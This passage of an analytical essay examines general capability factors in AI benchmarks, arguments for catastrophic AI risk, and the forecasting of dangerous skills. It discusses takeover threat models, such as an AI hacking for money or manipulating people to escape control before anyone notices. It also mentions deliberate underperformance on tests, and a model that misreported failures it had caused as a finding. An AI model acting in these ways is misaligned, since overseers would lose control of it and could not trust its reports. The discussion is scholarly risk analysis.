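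Epoch AI has tried to measure those gaps by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of these tests. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to find the relevant context and use the tools themselves. Reviewers marked the results against the rubric they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

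The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues treat this as failure, since a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. An average score makes it easy to underestimate how far the models are from completing whole tasks. If a task has ten items and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. Even at 95% per item, it would succeed only 60% of the time. Real rubric items are not independent, but a model can still average 65% while finishing almost no tasks.

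The errors were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an output budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where instructions can be precise and which benchmarks also cover well.

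In November 2026, Epoch AI reported tests of six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

This result is consistent with the general factor. In October, Astra tied for the highest ECI and for the lead in the work trial, so general capability may well predict which model does the work best. The trial shows that the best model can still fall short of the standard, as in group A of the table, though from a far higher level. The trial is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count 11 tasks in the October round, all from one research organisation, whose staff set the standard and judged the results.

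### Success across environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract of the common definitions in 2007: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the environment. An environment that needs one more bit counts half as much, so simple environments get most of the weight. No procedure can compute K for every environment, so the formula is an ideal that can't be used as a test.

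Like a breadth definition, the formula adds up one agent's results without reference to any other agent. Correlated scores could still help us estimate the sum, because if results in different environments rise and fall together, a modest sample of tests roughly predicts the rest. How well this works depends on the sample, and developers and evaluators choose benchmarks for their commercial or scientific interest, not to represent all possible environments. Evaluators could give models tests that differ in kind from the usual ones and check whether the general factor still predicts the results.

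*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes such a check. All ten of the standard benchmarks behind its 75% factor had loadings above 0.76 (the λ in Spearman's equation), so the factor by itself implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of them. The researchers concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. They then built a new set of tests, NeuroCognition, from three that psychologists use on people:

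- Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern.
- A spatial working memory test, in which the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already ruled out.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes.

Ten models took these tests, in text and image versions. Their average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, but even the lower end would be a substantial correlation. The models therefore ranked roughly the same on tests designed for human patients and volunteers as on ordinary benchmarks.

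The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception. Its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, though at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, among the six models with results on both. The 0.09 correlation is weak evidence of independence, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68 if all ten models were included. But the pattern fits the rest of the study, in which models did worse with images than with text on all three tests. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.63 on a spatial memory test with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information.

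People and models also failed in different ways. The 11 human volunteers scored 0.90 on spatial memory from recall and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record of moves, yet several scored near zero on the hard image version. Eight of the ten models struggled with different conditions than people did. A general factor in models can therefore look like the one in people in a correlation table but reflect different strengths. The ten models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses.

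### Efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is not the same as intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems with the same prior knowledge both reach 80% on an unfamiliar game, one after ten attempts and the other after 10,000, the first is much more intelligent by this definition.

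Most benchmarks measure what a model can already do, so a factor extracted from them mainly reflects acquired skill. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure improvement during the test itself. The model plays *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game, repeatedly and can keep notes between games. The benchmark covers the opening part of the campaign, which takes an experienced person two to four hours, and scores up to 21 objectives. Models are unlikely to have learned such an obscure game in training, and it involves so little spatial reasoning that poor vision can't explain a low score.

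The first results appeared on 1 July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games, and all three stayed far below the 20 objectives that an expert player had reached. Newer models outscored models from a year earlier because they started higher, not because they learned more. A general capability score would reflect the higher starting level but not the lack of improvement with practice.

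The records of play help explain the flat line. "Fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, which left them about 7.7 rounds. The models also explored little. Players could choose among 32 broad types of deck, yet in the practice games every model used its most-used type at least half the time. Even a written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

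Epoch AI cautioned that better tools or instructions might bring out more learning. An outside audit it commissioned from Generality Labs went further, concluding that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but was weaker because it did not draw out the models' best performance. A null result from this kind of set-up is better evidence about how models learn from their own notes than about how well they could learn under ideal conditions.

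### How quickly such gaps have closed

An obvious reply is that claims about a missing ability are often out of date within months, and EBR-bench is an example. Two months after the July report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *EBR-bench update* (October 2026), by Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen, reports that Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's trials had found the same card. Earlier models had used it too, but none had worked out its full potential.

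Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports revised results in which frontier models now perform above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The human scores come from 13 people who were paid to play for up to 60 hours under nearly the same conditions as the models.

In its revised results, Epoch AI also separated learning from starting skill by comparing each model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more from them. Learning on the job may therefore be becoming part of the general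 factor, but nobody could have predicted this in July from the correlations among existing benchmarks.

ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive games released in March 2026, comes from the research programme that Chollet began with his 2019 paper. By September, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the default software for running the test and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's version preserves the model's reasoning between moves, so that it can reuse earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, describes how the model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had made up. The 37-point difference between two runs of the same model shows that learning efficiency depends on the software around a model as well as on the model itself.

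These cases are good evidence against treating any current gap as permanent, but weaker evidence that the general factor already included the missing abilities. Epoch AI thought in July that focused training could probably improve play at *Earthborne Rangers* and that companies had not made it a priority. If a gap closes because a developer trains for it, the result is at least as consistent with separate skills as with a single ability.

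The gap in real work has narrowed less clearly. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and the models failed every task. By October, models could produce a basic chart well enough that Epoch AI dropped the task from its trial and partly automated that step of its daily work. The February and October trials used different tasks, so we can't compare them to measure the rate of progress. Since Epoch AI removes a task once models can do it, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay near 65% even as models become able to do more of the work.

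## Arguments for catastrophic risk that rest on a single scale of intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He treated intelligence as a single quantity, and a general capability factor looks like a measurement of it. The factor supports one part of the modern argument for catastrophe but gives little or no support to most of the other parts.

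### The argument in five premises

Three texts set out most of the modern argument: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of them lists its premises in quite this form, but the case they share needs roughly five:

1. Cognitive skills rise together, so a system that improves at some of them improves at most of them.
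2. The skills that rise include those that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and research.
3. The rise continues well past human level.
4. A system with much greater skill than people can gain decisive power over them.
5. The system has aims that conflict with ours.

If all five premises are true, people lose control of their future and may not survive. The argument needs every premise, so evidence for any one of them can raise the probability of the conclusion only so far. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a probability of 60%, and gives the other four together a probability of 10% if premise 1 is true. The conclusion then has a probability of 6%, and even a proof of premise 1 would raise it only to 10%.

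The texts are ambiguous about the first premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticize the "linear model", in which every mind has a place on one scale from less to more intelligent. They quote Bostrom, who certainly seems to use a single scale when he describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, matches the combined intellect of humanity and finally surpasses it.

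Bostrom, however, treated the single scale as a simplification, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, points out. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* responds to a critical review of *Superintelligence* by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and quotes Bostrom's remark that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. Bostrom also imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and wrote that we "would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do", since it might have special-purpose tricks for answering test questions. Whether the argument still works without a single scale depends on what each premise requires.

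### Do skills rise together?

The correlations between benchmarks are direct evidence for premise 1, at least for past systems. But the risk argument often concerns a system that focuses on one subject, designing better AI. The pattern would hold for that system only if improving one skill also improves the others, which correlations alone can't show.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. In his 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion", Hanson disputed the idea that intelligence is a single thing that can be improved. He pointed out that the world gets better through countless unrelated changes, and that few people expect to find a general theory of betterness that would speed them all up. He argued that "intelligence" similarly covers many mental abilities, which improve through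 separate innovations. In his view, a theory of intelligence might exist without giving its discoverer much power.

One reply, from Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, is that concepts are bundles of useful correlations and don't need a single underlying property. Someone who says that Mike Tyson is stronger than a grandmother is predicting that he would beat her at weightlifting, boxing and grip strength, and doesn't need to assume that strength has an essence. Alexander thinks that intelligence exists in the same way, and that this is enough to make the idea of an intelligence explosion coherent.

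The benchmark data support Alexander on what the word means, because calling a language model "more capable" helps predict its results on tests the speaker hasn't seen. But Hanson's objection also concerns how improvement happens, and the strength example supports him there, because no single exercise improves every lift equally, even though people who are good at one lift tend to be good at others.

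The history of language models partly supports both sides. One recipe, training larger networks on more text, improved many skills at once, which is closer to a general method than Hanson's comparison suggests. But developers needed more money, chips and data at each step. Progress since 2016 has looked little like the scenario that Hanson has criticized most, in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" pulls ahead thanks to one big innovation in software design (quoted by Muehlhauser, 2016, in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

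A second reply is to drop the single scale. MIRI prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not refer to intelligence. Chalmers assumes that we can build systems that program better than we do, that those systems can build still better programmers, and that programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities. If so, those reasoning abilities should explode along with programming ability. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* agrees that the argument works for a bundle of capacities, and calls this version only "slightly weaker".

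How much this weakens the argument depends on how much a gain in one skill spills over to others. Suppose a system raises its own programming skill by 30 points on a common scale. If 70% of the gain spills over, persuasion and strategy each rise by 21 points. If 10% spills over, they each rise by three, and the system is superb at programming but ordinary at persuasion and strategy. Both outcomes are compatible with a strong general factor among today's models.

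### Do the skills that bring power rise too?

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control: intelligence amplification (improving itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reader's guide to the chapter containing this list, describes some possible uses, such as hacking to steal hardware and money, or social manipulation to help a system escape human control. According to Premise 2, skills like these are among the ones that rise.

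The factor supports this claim to the extent that each superpower correlates with it. Suppose general capability and persuasion correlate at 0.7, and both follow a normal distribution across models. A model two standard deviations above average in general capability should be 1.4 above average in persuasion, with about a 2.5% chance of being below average. If the correlation is 0.4, that chance rises to 19%. A general score would still help predict persuasion, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that a very capable model must be persuasive.

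The evidence for such correlations is likely to be strongest for hacking and the technical parts of research, because it is easy to check whether a program runs or whether someone has broken into a system. It is likely to be weakest for strategy, because a political strategy may take years to succeed and has to work against people who are also adapting.

Bostrom has another argument for premise 2, which doesn't depend on correlation. A system with some of the superpowers could use them to get the others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is strong at AI research and uses it to build its own social skills. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion adds that the system could start with a different superpower, since a very persuasive system could get human researchers to help it, and one that is good at hacking could steal enough money to pay for research.

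Conversion makes premise 2 more plausible even if skills are separate, but it can be difficult. A system can practise programming millions of times an hour because a computer checks the result. To learn which arguments persuade a head of state, it would need data about heads of state or a very good simulation of them, and research ability alone doesn't supply either. The system would also have to convert its first superpower into others before anyone noticed it and restricted its use.

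Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion to start from uneven abilities. He thinks it requires far less than Good's condition, a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity. At most, he thinks, it would take an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann working on computer science at great speed and in many parallel copies, and he guesses that it would begin well before that. Such a system, he writes, might be very good at computer science but not yet very good at manipulating people. This weakens premise 1 as a starting condition and makes the argument depend more on conversion.

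### Does the rise continue past human level?

The argument depends on systems becoming far more capable than people, but a general factor does not show where human ability falls on its scale. Only a direct comparison with people can show how far a system exceeds them at a given skill, as it did when chess programs overtook grandmasters.

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For AI, k is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of one unit leads to gains of a half, a quarter and so on, and the total never exceeds two units. If k is 1.1, the gain in the fiftieth round of reinvestment is more than 100 times the first. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above one for AI, with short intervals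 between rounds.

Bostrom expresses the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, its optimization power is roughly proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

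A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) models a case in which designing smarter machines quickly gets harder. If the rate of improvement is proportional to log(I), intelligence at time T grows like T log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 100 and T = 200, intelligence would increase by a factor of 2.3, whereas exponential growth that doubled every ten units of time would increase it by a factor of 1,024. The post argues that machine design may well resemble chess, in which extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

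In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated, for example, that by the 2010s it took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling at its historical rate. Progress also tends to stall on its slowest component, and computing hardware faces physical limits. All of these raise recalcitrance in Bostrom's fraction.

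Yudkowsky replies with the history of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to produce each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains, so improving them doesn't seem to have become much harder on the way to human intelligence. He sees no reason why it should suddenly become much harder just above that level. People also seem far from the best possible design, since most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a fair argument against a barrier exactly at human level, but it is much weaker evidence about the rate of progress beyond it, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evolutionary record is hard to quantify.

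Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be placed on a scale. Even then, the shape of the growth depends on which scale we choose. If five ECI points always meant a doubling of METR's time horizon, as they roughly did when the index launched, a steady gain of 14 points a year would be linear growth on the ECI but exponential growth in the time horizon, which would increase sevenfold every year. A claim about explosive growth therefore has to be about something with natural units, such as the number of days a research project takes.

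How far AI can surpass humans may also differ from skill to skill. Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, makes this point in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022). No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because perfect play leads to a draw. AI might be able to surpass the best people at persuasion and long-range political forecasting by a lot, or only by a little. Since a general factor averages over many skills, it can keep rising even if the few skills that matter for gaining power have stopped improving.

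AIs could also surpass humans through speed alone. MIRI imagines scientist AIs that are no better than human scientists but think a million times faster, so they could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build it could matter more than the speed of thought. Typical benchmark scores measure whether an answer is right, not how long it took, so the general capability factor has little to do with this advantage.

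### Does greater skill bring decisive power?

Premise 4 can become true by definition. Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. MIRI replies that Bostrom doesn't claim it always would, and that the claim is trivial if "intelligence" just means a certain kind of power. But then premises 1 to 3 also have to be about power, and benchmark scores are poor evidence for them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that Bostrom never settles on one consistent concept of intelligence. An argument that uses the word to mean test performance in premise 1 and control over the world in premise 4 has premises that don't connect.

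In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that risk depends on power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is only one source of it. People became powerful through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, while their brains hardly changed. An AI system's power likewise depends on the accounts, money and machinery it can access, and its operators can limit that access even when they can't match its skill.

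Grace similarly argues that humans dominate other animals partly because they share knowledge among billions of people and across many generations, so comparing one human with one chimpanzee exaggerates what individual intelligence achieves. She also notes that the opponents of a powerful AI would have capable machines of their own. If AI developed as many bounded services with no single agent in charge, as Eric Drexler proposes, those opponents would be stronger still.

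Defenders of premise 4 reply that we can often predict who will win without knowing how. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue expected it to win although they could not predict its moves. If people could foresee exactly how a more capable system would beat them, they would be about as capable as it was. This is a good reason to take the possibility of defeat seriously even without a detailed account of how it would happen. However, both players in chess start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player, and a new AI system would start with far fewer resources than the rest of the world.

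Much therefore depends on how large a lead the first system could build up before its rivals caught up. Yudkowsky describes two extremes: a local scenario, in which a project that is seven days ahead turns that lead into an unbeatable technological advantage, and a global one, in which many similar systems trade improvements and none gets far ahead. He leans towards the local scenario because he expects very high returns on reinvestment. With a seven-day lead, a project would be about 4% more capable than its nearest rival if capability doubled every 120 days, and 128 times as capable if it doubled every day.

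In September 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on the ECI, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. A gap of that size looks more like the global scenario, but the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a much faster round of self-improvement would make a seven-week lead a larger gap in capability. Apart from this comparison between rivals, the general factor provides almost no evidence about premise 4.

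### Would its aims conflict with ours?

A general capability factor has no bearing on premise 5, which Bostrom defends with two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to acquire resources and to stop others from changing their goals. For example, a system whose goal was to prove theorems would have a use for every computer on Earth.

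A high score on a test of moral knowledge would show what a model knows about right and wrong, but not whether it aims to do right. A more capable model would probably score higher on such a test, as on most tests. Davis suggested that an AI able to understand human morality should not be hard to make moral. MIRI replies that an AI could understand morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Moral knowledge would be just as useful for deception as for good conduct.

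Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can't simply choose a model's aims, because training rewards behaviour and doesn't write goals into the system. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners without calories. Grace answers that a system's aims could differ slightly from ours without leading to disaster, and that a useful system need not pursue any goal single-mindedly. Settling this dispute would take evidence of how trained models behave when they have opportunities to misbehave, so even a perfect correlation between all cognitive skills wouldn't resolve it.

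### Risk arguments that do not need the factor

Several arguments for catastrophic risk start from particular capabilities, so they don't depend on there being a general ability. One is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), which considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, research, persuasion or strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand reasonably well how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

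He then estimated six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true:

- 65% that such systems become possible and affordable to build.
- 80% that people have strong incentives to build them.
- 40% that building them so that they don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive systems that do.
- 65% that some of them seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
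- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- 95% that losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe.

The product of these probabilities is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Correlation between skills matters only for the first line, which requires a system to have one or more powerful skills together with planning and awareness. The combination will arrive sooner if these rise together, but developers could still combine them on purpose if they don't, because a capable assistant that can't plan is less useful to customers.

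*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its argument on only one AI capability, accelerating research. It argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and confront people with new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and other hard decisions in rapid succession. Most of these dangers don't require an AI with hostile aims, so the argument doesn't need premise 5 either. The acceleration must reach many fields of technology, but capable people working in each field could provide some of that breadth.

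Misuse of one dangerous skill requires the narrowest range of abilities from a model. A person who wants to spread a pathogen or disable a hospital network supplies the aim, the plan and the money, so the model has to help only with the step they can't manage alone. Even a model with no skill in strategy or persuasion could be enough. In misuse cases, the general factor matters only as a possible way to forecast when models will gain the dangerous skill.

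### Would dangerous skills give any warning?

Many people who accept some version of the five premises expect a warning before the worst case. The blog post *There is no IQ for AI* describes their story in five steps: AI progresses, it passes thresholds that people recognize, alarming incidents make coordination easier, a period of very rapid change begins, and researchers solve the safety problem with help from AI that is not yet smarter than they are. The post argues that this story depends on an unstated belief in an "AI IQ", a single level that everyone can watch rise. Few people would endorse that belief if asked, but the post contends that it makes those who expect a warning feel safe waiting.

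The post gives two main reasons for rejecting an AI IQ. The first is that there are no well-replicated correlations between AI skills. Results from hundreds of models make this hard to defend, and several commenters objected to it at the time. The second, stronger reason is that abilities have come in "the wrong order". Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models wrote good essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word.

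One commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that people who believe in a strong general factor should be less confident of seeing warnings before a catastrophe. The more closely dangerous skills rise together, the less likely one is to appear alone. If hacking, persuasion and AI research all become dangerous in the same month, nobody sees a small disaster before the large one.

A small calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that a takeover requires three skills, and that any one of them alone would cause visible but limited harm. The warning period runs from the time the first skill becomes dangerous to the time the last one does. For each skill,

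general capability when the skill becomes dangerous = D + e

Here D is the skill's typical difficulty on the ECI scale, and e is a random departure from it. The standard deviation of e is small if the general factor is strong, say two points, and larger if the factor is weak, say ten points. If the departures are independent and normally distributed, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the average warning periods are as follows.

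| | All three difficulties at 170 | Difficulties at 160, 170 and 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong factor | 3 months | 17 months |
| Weak factor | 15 months | 21 months |

The commenter is right about the first column, where a strong factor cuts the warning from 15 months to three. Three months is about 3.4 ECI points, so a new model five points above the last one could skip the whole period. In the second column, a strong factor shortens the warning by only four months. It also makes the order in which skills arrive dependable, reducing the chance that the hardest arrives before the easiest from about 8% with a weak factor to almost zero.

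We can't use correlations to determine which column describes the real world, because they reflect only differences between models, while the order in which skills cross their thresholds depends on their difficulty. The post is therefore wrong to deny a general factor, but right that the factor doesn't guarantee a warning. Some abilities came in a surprising order because people misjudged how difficult they were, which can happen however strong the correlations are.

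The ECI estimates difficulty only for benchmarks, and a safe benchmark may be easier or harder than the dangerous skill it stands in for. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at a constant pace. If AI research is the first skill models acquire and progress then doubles in speed, the 17 months shrink to eight or nine.

Someone also has to notice the warning and act on it. The commenter treats detection as a separate condition that depends on effort and luck. *There is no IQ for AI* is pessimistic about the response, because people get used to each new event. Its example is the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded protection from being replaced by AI. The post argues that five years earlier, AI safety researchers would have called such a strike a warning, but hardly anyone treated it as one when it happened.

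Another commenter asked why evaluators couldn't simply build a good test for each dangerous skill and watch the results, which would require no single scale. He listed what might go wrong. The tests might be poor, evaluators might fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model might deliberately underperform. People might ignore the thresholds once models had crossed them, or models might cross all the important thresholds at once. He thought these problems were all either solvable or fairly unlikely. Only the last becomes more likely when skills rise together.

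## Forecasting a dangerous capability from a general score

A test for each dangerous skill shows what today's models can do. Developers and governments also want to know what next year's models will be able to do, because safeguards and laws take months to prepare. One common method is to project a general score, such as the ECI, to a future date and then convert that score into an expected result on a test of the dangerous skill.

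The first step is usually a straight line:

general score after t years = C₀ + g × t

Here C₀ is the best model's score today and g is the gain per year. The second step uses an S-shaped curve like the one in the ECI, because a benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose a hacking benchmark has difficulty D = 160 and slope α = 0.1 on the ECI scale (both numbers are invented). If the best model today has an ECI of 150, the curve predicts a score of 27%. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, it reaches 160 in eight months, when the predicted score is 50%. A score of 90% requires an ECI of about 182, which is 26 months away.

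A forecaster could instead draw a trend through the hacking scores themselves. But a new benchmark has few results, and most of them may be close to zero. If the last three models scored 1%, 2% and 3%, the next could plausibly score 4% or 30%. The general score adds information from dozens of other tests on which the same models score in the middle of the range. Using it requires the extra assumption that hacking ability will keep the same relationship to general capability in future models.

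### From training compute to capability

Older forecasts started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer trains a few models of different sizes with the same recipe, fits a curve to their results and extrapolates to a larger model. The curve applies only to that family of models, because other developers get more or less capability from the same compute.

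Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by putting capability between compute and performance. In simplified form, their hypothesis is:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ between families

score on a complex task = σ(β × capability + b), where β and b are the same for all families

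Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with equal capability should do equally well on the complex task, even if they come from different families. Forecasters can calculate capability from ordinary benchmark scores, so they can include commercial models whose developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

Ruan and colleagues tested the idea on 77 open models from 21 families, using eight standard benchmarks. The first principal component (PC1) explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components explained about 97%. Within each family, PC1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They predicted from all three components, so "capability" in the second equation is three numbers, each with its own weight.

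They then fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. Some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, were considered unpredictable because small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. With this many models, the sudden jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves, and the three components predicted them much better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves also predicted the newer models' results well.

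Their most relevant test for dangerous capabilities involved agents, systems that take many actions in a row to complete a task. They set aside the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted those models' results from models that scored more than ten points lower. Programming skill had a large weight in both predictions.

The S-curve also fits newer commercial models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used it to estimate the best GPQA Diamond score that models reach at each level of compute. A much more flexible curve gave largely the same estimates.

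These are strong results for the second step of a forecast. But Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's score on one test from its known scores on others. For next year's models, a forecaster must also predict the general scores.

### A backtest on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) added the step from date to general score and backtested the whole method, which means making predictions using only data from before some past date and comparing them with what happened afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They predicted scores on six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

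They first tested the conversion step alone, checking how well different measures of a model predict its benchmark scores. They left the target benchmark out of PC1 so that it could not help to predict itself. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.068 (6.8 percentage points) for PC1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for training compute and 0.146 for release date. Elo here is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

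Pimpale and colleagues then tested complete forecasts, counting errors only for models at the frontier.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Forecasting PC1 from date, and then the benchmark from PC1, worked best, with an error about a third lower than forecasting the benchmark directly from date. This is fair evidence that a general score improves forecasts. However, few models were at the frontier in each period, so the errors in the table are uncertain. Some test periods were only two months long, so they provide little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year ahead. The six target benchmarks are also much more similar to the ones used to compute PC1 than to a long hacking task.

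### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues next forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that involve repairing real software, and Cybench has 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench contains machine learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The forecasts used Elo rather than PC1 as the general score, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC1.

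They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, where elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing budget used to draw out a model's best performance. The low-elicitation forecast assumed the same simple set-up for every model, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. There was no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because it had no public leaderboard results.

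Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. It also gives the median forecasts from a survey about a year earlier, in which 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, predicted those scores.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
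|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

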